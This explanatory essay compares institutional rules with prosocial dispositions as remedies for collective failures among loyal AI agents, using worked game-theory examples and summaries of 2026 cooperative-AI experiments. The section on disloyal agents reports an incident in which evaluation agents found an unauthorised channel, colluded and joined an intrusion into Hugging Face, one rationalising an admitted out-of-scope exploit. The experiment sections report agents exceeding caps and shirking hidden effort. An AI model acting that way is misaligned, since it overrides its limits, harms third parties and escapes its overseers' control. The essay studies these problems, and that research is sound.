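# Changing the rules or changing the agents: two remedies for collective failures among loyal AI agents

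## How do loyal AI agents produce outcomes that none of their principals wants?

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone with little supervision, doing tasks such as searching, buying, negotiating or writing code. Today it is usually built around a large language model. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A loyal agent pursues its principal's interests within its instructions and gives no independent weight to anyone else's. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has mostly looked at one agent at a time.

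Many loyal agents, each doing its job well, can together overload a service, keep prices too high or use up a shared resource. This is a collective failure, an outcome of many agents' choices that leaves the group worse off than another outcome it could have reached. The usual cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that an action places on someone who is not party to it. For example, an agent that queries a public database ten thousand times for its user slows the database for everyone, but its instructions don't mention the other people affected. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such shared resources artificial commons, and their conference poster lists open-source codebases, public databases and computing power as examples.

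### Ten agents and one service

Suppose ten loyal agents, each with a different principal, share an online service. Agent i sends x_i requests, and X is the total from all ten. Traffic slows the service, so each request is worth less the more requests there are: its value is 110 − X. Agent i therefore earns

x_i(110 − X).

A loyal agent chooses x_i to maximize this product, taking the other agents' traffic as given. One more request brings in 110 − X, but it also lowers the value of each request the agent already sends by one. The agent stops adding requests when the gain equals the loss, at 110 − X = x_i. With ten identical agents, X equals 10x_i, so 110 = 11x_i and x_i = 10. The service carries 100 requests worth 10 each. Each principal gets 100, and the ten together get 1,000.

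No agent can do better by changing only its own number of requests. If the other nine each send 10, an agent that sends 9 or 11 earns 99. Game theorists call a set of choices with this property a Nash equilibrium.

The ten could do better together. Their total payoff is X(110 − X), which peaks at X = 55, or 5.5 requests each (a fraction is possible if requests are counted in thousands). Every request is then worth 55, each principal gets 302.5 and the total is 3,025, about three times the equilibrium total with little more than half the traffic. The difference arises because no agent's calculation includes the losses its requests cause the others. At the equilibrium, an agent that dropped one request would lose 1, while the other nine would gain 90 in total.

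A promise to send 5.5 requests each would not hold by itself. If nine agents kept it, the tenth would do best by sending 30.25 requests, which would earn its principal 915 instead of 302.5 and reduce the other nine principals' earnings to 166 each. A loyal agent will do this if its instructions allow it.

The ten agents are in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if all cooperated. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strict from partial dilemmas. In a strict dilemma, defecting is the better choice whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two suspects does better by informing on the other. In a partial dilemma, defecting is better only against some of the others' choices, as in the stag hunt, where hunters need one another to catch a stag but each can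 catch a hare alone. The ten agents' dilemma is strict if they can choose only between sending 5.5 requests and sending 10. Even when the other nine all send 10, an agent that sends 5.5 earns about 80 instead of 100, and the advantage of sending 10 grows when the others send fewer.

"Best" here means best for the ten principals, who are not always the only people who matter. The same formula describes a market (a Cournot market, in economics) in which ten sellers with no production costs each offer x_i units at a price of 110 − X. If the sellers cut their output from 10 units each to 5.5, they are acting as a cartel. Their income triples, while the buyers' gain, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, falls from 5,000 to 1,512.5. The combined gain of buyers and sellers falls from 6,000 to 4,537.5. Concern for others improves the overall outcome only if it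 extends to everyone the action affects.

### Two changes to one formula

There are two places to intervene: what an agent's choices pay, and what the agent aims at. Both fit into a longer version of the agent's objective:

x_i(110 − X) − t·x_i + w·(what the other nine earn).

In the game so far, a loyal agent faces no fee per request (t = 0) and puts no weight on other people's earnings (w = 0). An institutional remedy changes the rules, prices or penalties that agents face, but not their objectives. In the formula, it sets t. A dispositional remedy uses training or instruction to change what an agent aims at or refuses to do. In the formula, it sets w, and an agent with a positive w is called prosocial.

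When everyone sends 5.5 requests, one more request from agent i lowers the value of each of the 49.5 requests the others send by one unit. A fee of 49.5 per request makes the sender bear that cost. Economists call this a Pigouvian fee, a charge equal to the cost an action places on others. Under it, a loyal agent stops at 5.5 without caring about the other principals. After the fee, each principal keeps 30.25, less than the 100 it had in the congested service, while the service collects 2,722.5. The principals gain only if the service returns a little over a quarter of that to them, in a form that does not depend on how much each one sends.

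A cap of 5.5 requests per agent reaches the same traffic with no payment, and a penalty can enforce it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) models the rule-maker's change as a sanction subtracted from the agent's payoff, and shows that cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the sanction exceeds the largest gain from deviating. In the ten-agent game that gain is about 613, since an agent gets 915 by deviating and 302.5 by cooperating. The paper calls the sanction a Pigouvian correction, which is a little loose, because a Pigouvian charge is based on the harm to others, here about 1,225 across the other nine agents, while this sanction only has to exceed the deviator's gain. Sanctions also require people or systems that can detect a deviation, judge the evidence and impose the penalty.

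If each agent gives the other nine principals' earnings a weight of w relative to its own principal's, the agents settle at 110/(11 + 9w) requests each. A weight of 1, which counts all earnings equally, gives 5.5 requests. A weight of one half gives about 7.1 requests and total earnings of 2,770, so even partial concern for others recovers most of the loss, provided all ten agents have it. Huang and colleagues use a slightly different form, the agent's own payoff plus λ times the welfare of the whole group, including the agent. A λ of 1 corresponds to a w of one half, and w approaches 1 only as λ grows without limit.

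| Situation | Requests per agent | Total value | Each principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal agents, no remedy | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Loyal agents, fee of 49.5 | 5.5 | 3,025 | 30.25, plus any refund |
| Loyal agents, cap of 5.5 | 5.5 | 3,025 | 302.5 |
| Prosocial agents, weight 0.5 | 7.1 | 2,770 | 277 |
| Prosocial agents, weight 1 | 5.5 | 3,025 | 302.5 |

### Disloyal agents are a different problem

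In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, each meant to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain information about the evaluation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens its case for institutions with this incident because the agents' coordination produced shared aims that nobody had assigned.

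This incident is a poor example of loyal agents failing collectively. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, classed it as a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An agent that kept to its instructions would have stopped there. The agents also did not serve rival principals, since all of them were working for OpenAI. The incident is still relevant to how well a rule works when agents look for a way round it, and to how agents copy one another.

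Großmann argues that a harmful result does not by itself show that an agent was misaligned, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident. To judge alignment, one has to specify in advance what the agent was meant to do and then check its conduct against that. He also concedes that the experiments he cites on aligned agents forming bad collectives do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Simulated markets come closer to a clear example of loyal agents causing collective harm. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents divided up products among themselves without being told to collude, each pursuing the goal its designers had given it.

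### Who argues for which remedy

Törnberg, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, wants institutional design to become its own field of AI research. He starts from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities sustain fisheries and forests, which shows that the same population can do well or badly depending on its rules about membership, monitoring and sanctions. He derives seven design principles from this literature, but warns that rules which work on people may not work on agents that an operator can copy or replace at will.

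Pierucci and colleagues put less trust in what goes on inside the model, because they think a capable agent under pressure may treat its training and written instructions as optional. Human institutions can also rely on conscience, emotion and reputation, but AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so governing them has to depend entirely on formal sanctions. In a companion experiment, reported in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), enforced rules could suppress market-sharing compared with both no governance and a prohibition given only in the agents' prompts.

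Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, also leaves the agents' aims alone but doubts that a central authority can set the right price. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines each person having an AI agent that negotiates with everyone else's. A delivery truck's agent, for example, would face a higher price for entering the street of a child with asthma, and would either pay the residents or take another route. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle externalities through private bargains if bargaining were easy enough. Krier would still have the state enforce contracts and ban catastrophic acts outright, and the law and the provider's terms of service would limit an agent's loyalty.

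The case for changing agents' dispositions comes chiefly from Huang and colleagues. In their example, two firms' agents build software together under a contract that can forbid contributing nothing but cannot distinguish high effort from low. Two self-interested agents both choose low effort, and only agents that care about the joint result reach the best outcome. A theorem generalises the example to rules that cannot distinguish all the situations they cover. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents "must be built to be intrinsically prosocial", though they accept that well-designed mechanisms (rules and payments that turn self-interested choices into a good outcome) are also necessary.

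Huang is a joint first author of both this paper and the position paper on institutional design, and Truong and Zhijing Jin also co-wrote both. The two positions are compatible. Truong and colleagues argue that alignment techniques designed for an agent's responses to humans do not determine how agents share a resource, so researchers should test the "model-in-institution". They add that agent societies do not simply need more punishment, and that sanctions have to be proportionate, intelligible and reversible.

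Both remedies appear in cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems can work together for mutual benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, lists altruism, impartiality and trustworthiness among the traits that researchers should measure in agents, without claiming that each would be desirable, and notes that infrastructure outside the agents matters too. Tilli also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from how language models play games like the prisoner's dilemma, because the models have probably met those games in training, react to the wording and may recognise a test. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), had already included mechanism design in its agenda for the field. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language-model agents, describes its approach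 as "morality-agnostic" and looks for mechanisms under which even wholly selfish agents cooperate. Emanuel Tewolde, who presents that work in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, wants designers to know which infrastructure choices support cooperation in practice.

### Five tests for a remedy

Coverage is the share of the relevant agents that a remedy reaches. The shared service can charge a fee to every agent that calls it, whoever built the agent, but the fee applies only to that service. A disposition applies at every service the agent uses, but an agent lacks it if its developer or owner did not want it.

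Enforcement depends on whether someone can detect and penalize a breach. Requests are easy to count, but the weight w is internal to a model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless there is some way to certify w to other parties.

Evasion covers the ways an agent or its principal can escape the remedy's effect. Either can get around a cap per account by opening a second account. A principal who finds an agent too considerate can switch to another provider, and Krier expects competition to push providers towards agents that advocate strongly for their users.

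Speed of adaptation matters because the right rule changes with the circumstances. If a fault at the service cuts the 110 in the formula to 80, the best traffic falls to 4 requests per agent. Agents with a weight of 1 that notice the fault move to 4 at once. Loyal agents still facing the old fee of 49.5 drop to about 2.8 requests each, which yields 1,449 out of a possible 1,600. With no fee at all, they would reach 529.

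Both remedies can have side effects. A fee moves money from principals to the service, and a weight on fellow sellers' profits makes the sellers a cartel. The remedies can also interfere with each other. If agents with a weight of 1 also pay the full fee, and do not count the revenue as anyone's gain, they send only about 3 requests each, and the total falls from 3,025 to 2,412.

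## Can well-designed rules be enough on their own?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it among self-interested people. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed much of the field from the 1960s onwards. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, so the item goes to whoever values it most, even though the seller didn't know anyone's valuation beforehand.

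The same approach helps the ten agents that share an online service. The flat fee of 49.5 per request gave the best traffic on a normal day but cut it too far during a fault. If the service instead charges each agent 4.5 times the square of its requests, an agent that already sends x_i requests pays about 9x_i for one more. That equals the loss that request causes the other nine agents if they send x_i each. Every loyal agent then settles at 5.5 requests on a normal day and 4 during the fault, the best number in each case. The service doesn't need to know about the fault, because the agents do and the fee gives them a reason to act on it.

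*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) describes a planning agent that gives artificial learners extra rewards and penalties in social dilemmas without changing the learners themselves. The method can also be used when the planner does not know the learners' internal parameters. In certain games, the learners kept cooperating after the planner stopped.

In theory, well-designed rules could achieve even more. In *Efficient Incentives with Social Preferences*, Daske and March (2023) consider groups whose members may care about one another, but don't know how much the others care or stand to gain. They prove that any group of at least three can solve any allocation problem efficiently, with payments that sum to zero and terms each member expects to benefit from accepting. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have, and that one member's private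 information gives no clue to another's.

In that setting, the rule-maker lacks information about preferences, but the mechanism determines who gets what. Huang and colleagues ask what happens when no rule can control some of what the agents do.

### Two firms and the effort nobody can prove

In their example, two firms' agents share a software project, and a contract can require each agent to contribute but cannot tell high effort from low. Such a contract is incomplete, meaning that it cannot distinguish all the situations or actions that matter. Economists have found several reasons why contracts are incomplete: a court may be unable to verify a fact both sides know, detailed clauses cost money to draft, some situations are too complex to describe, enforcement can cost more than it is worth, and the parties sometimes leave terms vague on purpose.

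The payoffs below use the formulas from Huang and colleagues' experiments, with convenient numbers. Without a contract, each firm does best by holding back no matter what the other does, so both end up with −2. Once a contract forces both to contribute, they can choose only how much effort to make. Each cell gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

| | Firm B: high effort | Firm B: low effort |
|---|---|---|
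| **Firm A: high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **Firm A: low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

The total is highest, at 20, when both firms work hard. But if B works hard, A gains 2 by slacking, so two loyal agents will not both keep working hard. They will not both slack either, since a firm whose partner slacks gets 7 by working and 6 by slacking. In equilibrium one firm works and the other slacks, for a total of 19. The paper's introduction tells a simpler story, in which both firms end up making low effort. With these payoffs the contract raises the total from −4 to 19, and better motives could add only 1 more.

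An agent that cares somewhat about the other firm can recover that last unit. If A slacks, it gains 2 and B loses 3, so A will work hard if it weights B's payoff at least two-thirds as much as its own. In Huang and colleagues' notation, this threshold is a weight λ of 2 on total welfare.

### The argument step by step

Huang and colleagues begin with a finite set of possible states of the world, each with some probability. In every state, at least one combination of actions gives the highest total welfare.

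The designer of the rules cannot tell all these states apart. The language for writing rules divides them into groups, called cells, and a rule must treat all the states in a cell alike. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. If a service cannot detect faults, the normal day and the fault form an incontractible cell, because the best traffic differs between the two.

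The paper next assumes strict incontractibility (Property 5). This means that, whatever rule the designer picks, there is a positive probability of a state in which none of the best combinations is a Nash equilibrium for self-interested agents.

The cooperation gap of a rule M is then the expected difference between the best possible welfare and the welfare of the best equilibrium under M:

Δ(M) = E[W* − W(best equilibrium under M)].

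This measure favours the rules, since it assumes that the agents always find the best available equilibrium. Even so, Δ(M) is greater than zero for every available rule (Theorem 6), because every equilibrium falls short of the best outcome in the states covered by Property 5, and the difference cannot be negative in the other states. Nor can the designer bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero by trying better rules, since at least a fixed positive amount η is lost under every rule (Corollary 7).

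The paper has a matching positive result for prosocial agents. If only one combination reaches the highest welfare, a large enough λ makes it an equilibrium in every state. The paper also shows that where selfish agents already have an efficient equilibrium, giving them all the same concern for others never destroys it. In a strict dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting whatever the others do, each gets a higher payoff when all cooperate than in any selfish equilibrium. Prosociality therefore doesn't leave individual principals worse off in such a dilemma, as long as every agent has it.

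### What the theorem takes for granted

Theorem 6 is close to a restatement of Property 5. If some states have no efficient equilibrium under any rule, it follows almost at once that rules fall short of efficiency on average. The important question is when that assumption holds, and an incontractible cell does not guarantee it. For example, the fee on the square of each agent's requests is the same on the normal day and during the fault, yet it produces the best traffic in both. One rule can work in different states if the agents know which state they are in and the rule-maker can observe what they do.

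The paper's appendix gives two conditions under which Property 5 does hold in a strict dilemma. The first is that some breach leaves the same evidence as compliance, so fines and bonuses based on that evidence cannot change the agent's choice. The second is a limit on how much the rule-maker can pay or charge. In the ten-agent game, a cheater gains about 613 by ignoring the cap of 5.5 requests, so the cap will not hold if the largest fine the service can impose is 500.

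Hidden effort fits the first condition only if the results are hidden too. Suppose the two firms could prove to a court that their finished software fell short of the best standard, but not whose fault it was. A contract could then fine each firm 3 whenever the software fell short. A firm that slacked while its partner worked hard would get 12 − 3 = 9 instead of 10, and high effort by both would be the equilibrium.

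Huang and colleagues accept that their result fails in completely contractible settings, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider such settings unrealistic. They have also softened their claim. In the May 2026 abstract, they wrote that "no realistic mechanism" could eliminate the welfare loss, but the later abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning website has "no common mechanism". The later wording is easier to defend because it allows for unusual rules that avoid the problem, although a shared penalty for a poor joint result is not especially unusual.

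In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties who cannot describe future events may still write an optimal contract, provided they can forecast the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Huang and colleagues answer that other economists doubt parties can make such commitments, and they let the agents in their fishing experiment rewrite their contract every month. The experiment shows how models renegotiate, but not whether they could commit not to. Software may be better at this than firms, since a platform can be set to reject amended contracts.

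Prosocial agents also need information that the rule lacks. The positive result assumes that they "observe the information needed to identify" the best combination of actions. This is reasonable when an agent knows its own effort, or when it acts in June, knowing the facts, under a contract written in January. The assumption fails when nobody knows the facts in time. Huang and colleagues partly justify their theorem by pointing to randomness that no rule language could remove, but an agent that must act before a random event is resolved can't take the outcome into account either, however much it cares.

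Corollary 7 follows from the appendix, but only under certain assumptions. Let γ be the smallest welfare loss from any combination of actions other than the best one. Every rule fails in at least one state, so its average loss is at least γ multiplied by the probability of the rarest state. This bound requires finitely many states and actions. If agents can send any fraction of a request, their traffic can come arbitrarily close to the best figure, so there is no smallest loss and the bound disappears. The proof also counts only equilibria in which each agent settles on one action, and assumes that at least one exists. In some games, every equilibrium involves agents randomising, and an agent that picks the best action 99 times in 100 may lose less than γ on average.

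A positive gap can also be very small. If the fault affects one day in ten and the service may charge only a flat fee per request, the best fee is 48.15. That fee loses about 14 a day, less than half of one per cent of the achievable average of 2,882.5. The theorem proves that there is some loss, but its size depends on the case.

### Twenty-seven thousand games

Huang and colleagues tested the argument on five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. In each of 27,000 games, two copies of the same model saw the payoffs and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Each game was presented as a story. In one, two companies that rent out AI models decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud, and whether to back them with real monitoring and human review or with a box-ticking exercise.

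Each game had a two-action version and a four-action version, and in the latter each action also had a hidden effort level. Some pairs played without a contract. Others negotiated one over up to five turns, knowing that nobody would enforce it. In the remaining games, a separate model turned the agreement into a program that could fine players, transfer points between them or override their actions, but could not refer to effort. The prompts told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no instruction about whose payoff mattered.

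The table gives the percentage of four-action games that ended in exactly the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models.

| Game and agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, selfish | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unprompted | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, prosocial | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, selfish | 15.1 | 16.7 | 32.1 |
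| Stag hunt, unprompted | 28.1 | 94.4 | 82.4 |
| Stag hunt, prosocial | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

Selfish agents under enforced contracts fell 60 percentage points short of the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 points short in the stag hunt. When there was no effort for the agents to hide, the shortfall was 16 points in both games, which is small enough to be due to chance. The theory predicts this pattern.

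Under enforced contracts, selfish agents took the cooperative action in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, yet only about 40% and 32% of the games, respectively, reached the best outcome. The agents kept to the part of the agreement that the program could check but put in less effort. Defection had moved, in the paper's words, to "whichever margin the contract leaves uncovered".

The gap looks larger than it is partly because the measure counts only the best outcome as a success. A game in which one firm works and the other coasts is a failure, even though it yields 19 out of 20 in the example above. In payoffs, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% in the stag hunt. Some of the loss also came from badly written contracts. Despite enforcement, selfish GPT-4o agents reached the best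 outcome in under 1% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 61% for Gemma. GPT-4o wrote less effective contracts even in the simple games, where effort played no part.

The unprompted agents matter most in practice, because developers and users will not necessarily tell their agents to be selfish. A contract took them from 9% to nearly 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced contract worked at least as well as an enforced one. Effort was just as hidden from these contracts, but most of the agents worked hard anyway. The prompt may explain part of this, since a published example includes the line "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms" below the agreement, which is itself a small push towards cooperation.

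### Nine hundred fishing seasons

The other experiment ran for longer. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons, and at the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time, and the group catches 600 tons over twelve months. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends. The growth rate was random in half of the 900 runs. The researchers also varied how many agents were prosocial, from none to all five.

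Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake alive about four months longer. Unenforced written agreements added about 32 tons with fixed growth and 30 with random growth. Enforced contracts did not raise the catch, and with fixed growth they lowered it by about 28 tons.

When growth is fixed, incompleteness cannot explain that failure, because "10 tons each" is a perfect one-line rule. The agents wrote bad rules. One group of GPT-4o agents limited everyone to 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons, with a two-month forfeit for anyone who took more. In groups with no prosocial agents, enforced contracts raised the lake's average survival from 6.2 to 8.3 months, but the agents used less of what the lake could yield. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract in force was provably inefficient.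 So rules can fall short because agents draft them badly and rarely revise them, even when a complete contract is possible.

Selfish agents also kept trying to exceed their caps. They tried to take more than the contract allowed in 28.2% of rounds when a program enforced it by cutting their catch to the limit, and in 38.7% of rounds without enforcement. In a further test, Grok 4.1 Fast received one fixed contract, and only the prompt's statement about enforcement changed. When the prompt said the contract would be enforced, violations fell from 27.3% to 4.0% in the one-shot games and from 84.7% to 51.3% in the fishing game. This test covered only one model, and the fishing contract allowed each agent only 3 tons, far less than a full lake can sustain, so many of the fishing violations would not have harmed the fishery.

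Huang and colleagues write that contracts work less well when growth is random, while prosocial agents do as well as before. But their figures for the total catch show little decline in how well contracts worked. Unenforced agreements raised the catch almost as much as they did with fixed growth, and enforced ones reduced it by less. Prosociality still raised the catch, by 109 tons.

### How prosocial are the models already?

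To measure the models' own inclinations, Huang and colleagues used the two-action games that unprompted agents played without a contract. They estimated the λ that best fit the moves under a model of noisy choice, in which a player usually but not always picks the option with the higher value.

GPT-4o scored at least 4.10, which corresponds to weighting the other player's payoff at least 0.8 times as heavily as its own. This is a lower bound because GPT-4o's choices were noisy and the method doesn't separate noise from generosity well. GPT-5.4 scored 0.11, and GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma and Grok scored zero. The last four are statistically indistinguishable from purely self-interested players, and a slightly negative weight would have fitted GPT-5.4 Mini's moves better. Tewolde likewise finds that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning.

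The paper concludes that four of the five models would not close the cooperation gap "out of the box". But in its own table, the same four models, still unprompted, reached the best outcome in 80% to 96% of prisoner's dilemmas once they had an enforced contract, including those with hidden effort. A λ estimated from games without contracts therefore does not predict what a model will do after it has made an agreement, and should not be read as a fixed trait of the model.

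The prosocial agents in these experiments were prosocial because their prompts told them to be. In the fishing game, the prompt stated that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, "you get 50 as reward". A selfish agent with a contract that paid it by the group's total catch would be told much the same thing. The experiment shows that models pursue a group goal competently when they are given one. It does not show whether a prosocial disposition instilled by training would hold up as well when the agent's own principal wanted something else.

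### Substitutes and complements

Huang and colleagues describe rules and prosociality as substitutes when a contract can specify everything that affects welfare, because the contract then secures nearly all of the gain and prosociality adds little. When a contract cannot specify everything, they describe the two as complements, with prosociality recovering most of what the contract misses.

The first half of the claim fits the small gap in the games without hidden effort. The second half depends on what "complement" means. Economists usually call two things complements when each makes the other more valuable, and the figures do not show that. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, moving from selfish to prosocial agents was worth 99.5 points without a contract and 61 points with an enforced one, so the contract reduced the gain from prosociality. Fully prosocial agents gained almost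 nothing from contracts. The results for unprompted agents better support using both contracts and prosocial agents, because unprompted agents did badly without an agreement and well with one, and part of the improvement came from effort that no agreement could require.

In the one-shot games, however, a prosocial agent always played against a copy of itself with the same instruction. In the fishing runs with mixed groups, a single selfish agent among prosocial ones could be enough to empty the lake.

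## Can prosocial agents be enough on their own?

The ten agents on the shared service would reach the best traffic without any fee, cap or penalty if each counted the other principals' earnings as fully as its own principal's. The reasoning is the same as for loyal agents, with one extra term. One more request from agent i brings in 110 − X. It costs the agent's own principal x_i, and it costs the other nine principals X − x_i between them. An agent that gives other people's earnings a weight of w stops adding requests when

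110 − X = x_i + w(X − x_i).

With ten identical agents, X = 10x and X − x_i = 9x, so x = 110/(11 + 9w). This gives the earlier figures of 7.1 requests per agent at a weight of one half and 5.5 at a weight of 1.

### Five prosocial agents and five loyal ones

That formula holds only if all ten agents have the same weight. Suppose instead that five have a weight of 1 and five are loyal. A fully prosocial agent cares only about the group's total earnings, which fall with every request beyond 55. The five loyal agents send well over 55 requests on their own, so a prosocial agent's best choice is to send none. Each loyal agent then sends 110/6, or about 18.3, requests and earns 336, for a total of 1,681.

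The prosocial agents together gave up 50 requests, and the loyal agents added back almost 42. Total earnings are still higher than the 1,000 that ten loyal agents earn, but they all go to the loyal agents' principals. The other five principals' earnings fall from 100 each to nothing. A milder concern for others would not protect them, because in this group an agent that gives others a weight of one fifth or more withdraws completely.

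| Loyal agents among the ten | Total traffic | Each loyal agent's principal earns | Each prosocial agent's principal earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – | 302.5 | 3,025 |
| 1 | 55 | 3,025 | 0 | 3,025 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 1,344 | 0 | 2,689 |
| 5 | 91.7 | 336 | 0 | 1,681 |
| 9 | 99 | 121 | 0 | 1,089 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | – | 1,000 |

A single loyal agent is enough to end the fair division among principals. The total is still as high as it can be, but one principal gets everything. As more agents are loyal, the total gradually falls.

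The principals can anticipate this when they choose their agents. Whatever agents the other nine have, a principal earns more with a loyal agent than with a fully prosocial one. If the others are all prosocial, it earns 3,025 instead of 302.5, and if they are all loyal, it earns 100 instead of 0. Choosing an agent is therefore also a strict social dilemma, since all ten would earn more if they all chose prosocial agents than if they all chose loyal ones. Prosocial agents solve the problem of how many requests to send only if something else determines which agents people use.

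### When altruism makes traffic worse

In the ten-agent game, adding fully prosocial agents never lowers the total. Researchers who study traffic on roads and computer networks have found that this is not true in general. They measure inefficiency by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost anyone could arrange. (For the ten loyal agents, who have earnings rather than costs, the equivalent ratio is 3,025 to 1,000, or about 3.)

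In the standard model, a very large number of drivers each choose a route. A selfish driver takes the fastest one. An altruistic driver takes the route with the smallest sum of its own delay and the delay its car causes everyone else. If all drivers are altruistic, total delay is as low as possible on any network. If all are selfish and delays rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, credits Chen and Kempe with the first study of altruism in such games, which found that the price of anarchy falls as drivers become more altruistic.

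That reassuring result depends on the road layout and on who may use which road. Suppose there are three parallel roads for 100 cars and 100 delivery vans. Road A always takes 19 minutes. Road B takes 0.1 minutes for each vehicle on it, so it takes 10 minutes when 100 vehicles use it. Road C always takes 10 minutes, but the vans have no permit for it. When everyone is selfish, the vans take road B, the cars take road C, and everyone arrives in 10 minutes, for a total of 2,000 minutes.

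Now the vans' owner makes them altruistic. A van on road B counts its own 10 minutes plus the tenth of a minute it adds for each of the 100 vehicles there, about 20 minutes in all, so it prefers road A. As vans leave, road B becomes faster than road C, and cars move from C to B until road B again holds 100 vehicles. In the end all the vans are on road A, road C is empty, and the total is 2,900 minutes. Nobody arrives sooner than before, because each van considered the drivers it was delaying but not the drivers who would take its place.

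The example is a slight variation on one in Hill and Brown (2024), *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*. Three such roads are also the worst case in Brown (2020), *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. When delays are linear, altruists can raise total delay to as much as 1.5 times its all-selfish level. The harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. With a tenth or nine tenths altruistic, the factor is at most 1.1. The worst-case factor is larger when delays rise more steeply, and can reach 3 when they grow with the fourth power of traffic.

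The title of Brown's paper compares two worst cases. Partial altruism can raise the selfish total by as much as half, while selfishness can raise the best possible total by as much as a third. Neither figure is an estimate for a typical network.

Hill and Brown prove that adding altruistic drivers never increases total delay if three conditions hold. The network must consist of roads joined end to end or side by side, every driver must be able to use every route, and every connected sequence of roads from start to finish must be an allowed route. The van example breaks the second condition. Another example breaks the third by closing one sequence of roads to everyone, and there, making half the drivers altruistic raises total delay from 4 to 5. AI agents will often fail the second condition, because their principals hold different subscriptions and permissions.

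Altruism can also go wrong when every agent is altruistic. Suppose ten firms split the 5,000 yearly cost of an old computer system, and a new one that could serve all ten costs 400. A loyal agent pays 500 for its firm now and would pay 400 after moving alone, so it moves, and the others soon follow. A fully prosocial agent compares the total cost to all ten firms. If it moves alone, the old system still costs 5,000 and the new one adds 400, so all ten agents stay with the old system.

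Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, show that this is a general pattern in cost-sharing games, where the bound on the price of anarchy grows without limit as the weight on others (their α, w here) approaches 1. In games with a limited number of players and linear congestion, giving every player the same weight raises the bound from 2.5 to 3. In the simplest case, where each player picks one of the same set of machines, the bound falls from 4/3 to 1. The best equilibrium, as opposed to the worst, tends to improve with altruism in both cost-sharing and congestion games. Altruistic agents are content to stay at a good outcome, but they can also get stuck at a bad one that they could only leave together.

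### Agents that persuade and agents that set an example

Language-model agents can talk, so a prosocial agent may be able to lead a group out of a bad outcome. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, a team discussed and voted on whether to cooperate with the other team. Both teams gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one team defected, it gained 6 at the other's expense. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on cooperative arguments written by a larger model. Placing this "seed" among four copies of the original Qwen3-14B raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%.

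The seed worked by persuasion. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated only 38% of the time. Some of the effect lasted after the researchers removed the seed from teams that had settled into cooperation. The cooperation rate in those teams fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, though the remaining agents could still see how earlier rounds had ended.

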